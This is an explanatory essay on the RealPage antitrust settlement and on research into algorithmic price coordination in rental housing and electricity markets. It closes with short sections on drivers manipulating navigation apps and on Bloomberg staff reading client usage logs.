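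The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. The department alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data and to use software that aligned their prices. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, because other suppliers could not match its pool of data without making similar agreements. Some of the alleged alignment came from rules that overrode the models. For example, the software used competitors' data to set a floor and a ceiling for each recommendation. It never recommended a rent below the floor, but it could go above the ceiling. Rival landlords also allegedly discussed pricing strategies at meetings that RealPage ran.

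RealPage denied wrongdoing. Its lawyer argued that pooling anonymous private data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies (Rico, 2025, *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software*). The data included the rents tenants actually paid, which are typically lower than advertised rents. The argument has some plausibility, because a landlord who sees only advertised rents will overestimate what its rivals charge.

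### Separate rules for live answers and for training

The US Department of Justice and RealPage proposed a settlement of their antitrust suit on 24 November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing.

When the software makes a live recommendation, it may now use only public data and the landlord's own private data. The Justice Department allowed two exceptions. If a building has less than two years of records and the landlord has no comparable building, the software may use records from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. It may not use the same records for two owners in the same area. The software may also make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024.

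The rules for training are looser. RealPage may train its models on rivals' private data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease still in force. If a one-year lease began on 1 January 2025, RealPage may train on its data from January 2026. If the lease ran for 15 months, RealPage would have to wait until it ended in March 2026. Only about 7% of leases last longer than a year, so the settlement treats any lease data at least 16 months old as coming from a lease that has ended. Even then, RealPage cannot train on rents, except that it may use renewal offers to train one model. Its existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and new models cannot distinguish between places.

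The settlement also changes the rules that overrode the models. Limits on price changes must be the same for increases and decreases, and each landlord must set its own limits. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years.

The rule for live recommendations works much like keeping each user's data in a separate context. The drawback of both is that the software can't use a sudden drop in one landlord's applications to warn others early that demand is weakening. A landlord's false report could still affect a rival through training, but not for at least a year, and only mixed with many other landlords' data.

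These rules still allow rivals to run the same software on the same public data, which can also align prices. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) models two firms whose algorithms decide which customers to offer a discount. If each algorithm classifies 80% of customers correctly and their errors are independent, a customer who can afford only the discounted price gets no discount from either firm 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If their errors are identical, this happens 20% of the time. The paper proves that more correlated errors always hurt customers, and that a firm will sometimes choose a less accurate algorithm because it errs in the same way as its rival's.

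Their model shows that a ban on sharing private data removes only one source of alignment, though it doesn't measure the effect on rents. "Public" can also be a broad category. In a proposed settlement with a landlord, the Justice Department (2026) specified that information does not count as nonpublic merely because it requires a paid subscription.

### Better forecasts or higher markups?

A landlord that starts using RealPage and raises its rents may have learned that demand is stronger than it thought, or it may be competing less. Calder-Wang and Kim looked for cases where the two explanations predict different outcomes.

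| Comparison | If the software only forecasts demand better | If it coordinates rents |
|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a downturn | Users charge less and have fewer empty units | Users charge more and have more empty units |
| Users and non-users in a recovery | Users charge more and have more empty units | Users charge more and have more empty units |
| Users with more neighbours on the same software | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Rents rise and occupancy falls |

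One study of rent-setting software combined rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019 with a record of which companies used which software, compiled from archived surveys, press releases and social media. During the 2008–2010 recession, users charged less than non-users and filled more units, so the software helped landlords respond to demand. But where more neighbouring buildings used the same software, users charged more and had more empty units, which better forecasting alone cannot explain. Higher running costs in those neighbourhoods could explain it, although there is no obvious reason why costs would be higher where more buildings use the same software.

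Calder-Wang and Kim therefore tested whether landlords set rents to maximise their own profit or the combined profit of everyone using the same software. Suppose a building has 100 tenants who each pay $2,000 a month and cost $1,000 to serve. If raising the rent to $2,100 drove away 10 of them, the owner's monthly profit would fall from $100,000 to $99,000. But if three of the ten moved to buildings using the same software and brought in $1,000 of profit each, the group would make $102,000 from the original tenants. The landlord would therefore raise the rent only if it were maximising the group's profit.

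To run the test, they estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between buildings. They then calculated what each building's costs would have to be for its rent to make sense under each assumption. If an assumption is right, unexplained differences in these costs should be unrelated to how many close substitutes a building has, because substitutes affect the rent it can charge but not its running costs.

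From 2009 to 2017, the data fitted group profit maximisation significantly better than competition, both among YieldStar's users and among those of LRO, which then belonged to another company. The test found no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. For the two years after RealPage bought LRO, the test could not distinguish full coordination across the merged group from competition, perhaps because RealPage still ran the two products separately.

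Calder-Wang and Kim estimated the effect of coordination in 2019 at about $25 a month per home. Across 4.2 million homes, that is $105 million a month, or about $1.26 billion a year (the paper's annual figure, $1.5 billion, does not match its monthly one). The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also tried to isolate this effect and estimated it at $70 a month, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, by the housing group NLIHC. But the Council of Economic Advisers' appendix, CEA (2024), takes its figures for tenants' sensitivity to rent from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, so the two estimates are not independent.

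An article on PYMNTS suggests why the $25 estimate is fairly small. When nearly every apartment is full, neighbouring buildings have little room for tenants who leave, so landlords gain less by coordinating. In the example, the group gains nothing from the three departing tenants if the other buildings have no vacancies. The estimate also predates AI Revenue Management, which RealPage launched in 2020.

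### Batteries that share a bidder

Electricity markets allow a more direct test, because researchers can see every bid. In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) studied large batteries in Australia's national electricity market between April 2025 and February 2026. The batteries mostly charge around midday, when solar power is plentiful, and sell in the evening. Every five minutes, the market operator accepts the cheapest offers that meet demand and pays all accepted sellers in a region the same price. Most owners use an outside company's software to bid. Two products, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, run two thirds of the battery capacity whose software Eschenbaum could identify.

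In July 2025, a reform made public how much energy the batteries in each region had stored five minutes earlier, and how much each battery had held the previous day. With this data, the batteries responded better to shortages, offering power at higher prices when it was scarce and at lower prices when it was abundant. Bids from rival batteries with the same software also moved together more closely, as critics of the RealPage settlement might expect.

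Bids that move together can still serve each owner's separate interests, so Eschenbaum looked at moments when a battery had left some of its power unsold by offering it at slightly more than the market price. He reran the market as if the battery had offered that power at the market price. Suppose the extra sale would have earned the owner $400 but lowered the price, costing other owners with the same software $500. Software acting only for this owner would make the sale. Software would forgo it only if it gave the other owners' profits at least 80% as much weight as this owner's, because 0.8 × $500 = $400.

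An owner may also hold power back to sell it later at a better price. Eschenbaum allowed for this by estimating each week what stored energy was worth from the previous 90 days of prices. His copy of the market's clearing program was accurate, with a typical error of five cents per megawatt-hour.

The test covered 15,882 cases in which a battery could have sold more power in a five-minute evening period. When one company's software ran between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity priced near the market price, the bids were best explained by a weight close to one on other clients' profits, as if those profits mattered as much as the owner's. Below 30% there was no sign of this, though the sample was large enough to detect it. Above 70%, too few cases involved several owners to test this. Eschenbaum also formed 500 comparison groups from batteries with different software, and none explained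 the unsold power as well as the real groups did.

The estimated cost to consumers was $5.5 million a year. The estimate assumes that everyone else's bids would have stayed the same, and the test includes only 19 batteries running two products. Eschenbaum's results are still stronger evidence than the rent study in one respect, because he could calculate how a different bid would have changed prices, while Calder-Wang and Kim had to estimate how tenants would react to a different rent. However, their study covers years when many landlords had not yet adopted the software, which gave them a comparison group.

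### What a provider would choose to build

A company that sells pricing software earns money from subscriptions, so its interests may differ from those of its clients as a group. Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, ask what algorithm such a company would design if it had no agreement with its clients. In their model, each firm sells a − bp + dP units in a local market, where p is its own price, P is its rivals' average price and a is the strength of local demand. Only the software company can observe a. Firms decide whether to subscribe and whether to follow the price recommendations.

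The provider makes prices vary more with demand than competing firms would, but it does not raise the average price. A higher average would also benefit a firm without a subscription, because its rivals would charge more, so firms would pay less for the software. Non-subscribers cannot tell strong markets from weak ones, so the provider can sell prices that vary with demand. If every firm subscribes and charges the recommended price, the price rises by 1/(2b − 2d) for each extra unit of demand, compared with 1/(2b − d) if the firms knew the demand but set their own prices. With b = 1 and d = 0.5, when demand is 3 units above average, the firms would add $2 to the usual price and the provider would add $3. When demand is 3 units below average, they would subtract the same amounts.

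Subscribers are then tempted to undercut the recommended price in strong markets. The provider deters them by threatening to withdraw its service, and it can recommend larger price swings if they value future access. *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, which presents an earlier model of this kind, finds that prices that respond more to demand make consumers worse off and raise the industry's profit. Buyers face the highest prices when most of them want to buy. Harrington had worked for a defendant in related private litigation, but nobody connected with that case funded his paper with Ortner.

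Calder-Wang and Kim's results do not fit this model well. In the model, wider use of the software leaves average prices unchanged and lowers prices where demand is weak. In their data, landlords with more neighbours on the same software charged higher rents in nearly every year, including most years when demand was weak. Harrington (2025), in *An economic test for an unlawful agreement*, proposes that if users' prices rise with the rate of adoption, this is a sign that firms agreed to adopt the software together. Under such an agreement, the provider would design the software to maximise the firms' joint profit, as a cartel manager would.

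*Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing* (Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, 2026) examines whether an algorithm should be allowed to respond to changes in demand for a rival's product. If each firm designs its own algorithm, sharing this information increases total welfare but hurts consumers. If one provider designs the algorithm for all of them, sharing reduces total welfare and hurts consumers more. The provider's objective makes each price follow the others more closely, and shared data strengthen this effect. This result supports the settlement's ban on using rivals' private data in live recommendations. It is weaker evidence about training on old data, because the model concerns prices that respond to rapid changes in demand.

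### Effects without a known intent

The rent and battery studies provide good evidence that users of the same software behaved as if they cared about each other's profits, but neither can show that anyone intended this. Calder-Wang and Kim list several ways coordinated rents could arise. RealPage might have programmed its software to maximise joint profit, or it might have underestimated how strongly tenants react to rents. Landlords tend to raise rents when demand is high, so a simple comparison of past rents and occupancy would suggest that tenants hardly mind an increase. Software based on that mistake would recommend excessive rents to all its users, who would profit even though nobody had planned it.

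A laboratory experiment supports the idea that advice alone can be enough to align competitors' choices. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025), participants played competing firms that each chose how much to produce. They aligned their choices with an algorithm's biased recommendation even though they could not communicate. The experiment had few competitors and a known final round, so it doesn't show how long such alignment would last among landlords.

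*Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) explains that intent matters legally because US courts generally look for evidence of an agreement between competitors. High prices that firms reach independently are usually lawful. Internal documents are better evidence of intent than prices are. In its complaint, the Justice Department quoted RealPage and its clients as saying that a rising tide raises all ships, which suggests that they expected rents to move together. But the settlement ended the case against RealPage before a trial could test this evidence.

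A class action by renters also ended without a verdict. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court approved the settlement. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group). The size of a settlement is weak evidence of guilt, since companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

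Outsiders cannot easily tell when a rent came from an algorithm that used competitors' data, because landlords do not have to disclose it, as *Measuring Racial Disparities in Rent Growth Under Algorithmic Landlord Concentration* (2026) points out. Under the settlement, however, the Justice Department can inspect RealPage's code. That could reveal whether the software counts other clients' profits, which cannot be determined from rents alone.

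### Drivers who mislead a navigation app

People who manipulate navigation apps have often explained what they were doing, so their intent is often clear, but the effects are less certain. Apps such as Waze and Google Maps estimate traffic from the movements of users' phones. Waze also lets drivers report accidents and hazards, so anyone who wants a quieter street has a reason to make a false report.

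In 2016, the *Washington Post* described a resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, who sent Waze false reports of crashes and speed traps on his street at rush hour for about two weeks, until Waze removed him. An app can catch a single user's false report by comparing it with data from other phones, because cars passing at normal speed contradict a report of a blocked road.

Simulated vehicles can defeat this check by also supplying false speeds. In 2014, two students at the Technion in Israel made Waze display a nonexistent traffic jam by creating thousands of fake users who appeared to be stuck in traffic. In 2016, *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* showed that even one simulated device could make Waze reroute traffic. Many such devices together could also track real drivers, because the app showed users who was nearby.

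The Santa Barbara team proposed a defence in which phones that pass each other on the road keep a verified record of the meeting. Simulated cars never meet real ones, so over time they stand out as an isolated group. The team tested this defence only in simulations, and it would be less effective against real phones. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 phones through Berlin in a handcart, and Google Maps showed the nearly empty streets as congested. Google responded that it could already tell cars from motorcycles in several countries, but could not yet tell cars from handcarts.

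These demonstrations are several years old, and the same tricks may not work on today's apps. They provide little evidence of how much time real drivers lost. But they show how easily one person can pose as many drivers, and the routing scheme of Rogers and colleagues assumes that nobody does this.

### When the operator's staff are watching

Users of a shared system may also have to worry about the people who run it. Banks and investors rent terminals from Bloomberg for market data, news and messaging, and the company also employs journalists who report on those clients. In 2013, Goldman Sachs complained after a Bloomberg reporter asked whether a Goldman partner had left and mentioned that the partner had not logged in recently. Bloomberg's reporters could see when a client had last used the terminal and how often the client used broad types of functions, such as news or bond data. Bloomberg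 said they could not see trades or private messages. Its editor-in-chief apologised, and the company cut off the reporters' access.

The reporter did not need access to the terminal's answers, because the lack of activity was informative enough. Separate contexts and caches would not have prevented this, since they protect users from each other and not from staff who can read the logs. The RealPage settlement addresses a similar risk by barring advisers who help landlords set rents from revealing one landlord's private data to another. The advisers must confirm every year, under penalty of perjury, that they have not done so. The logs of an AI oracle would need at least as much protection, because they contain the questions themselves, and a firm that asks about demand in one city reveals where it may expand next.
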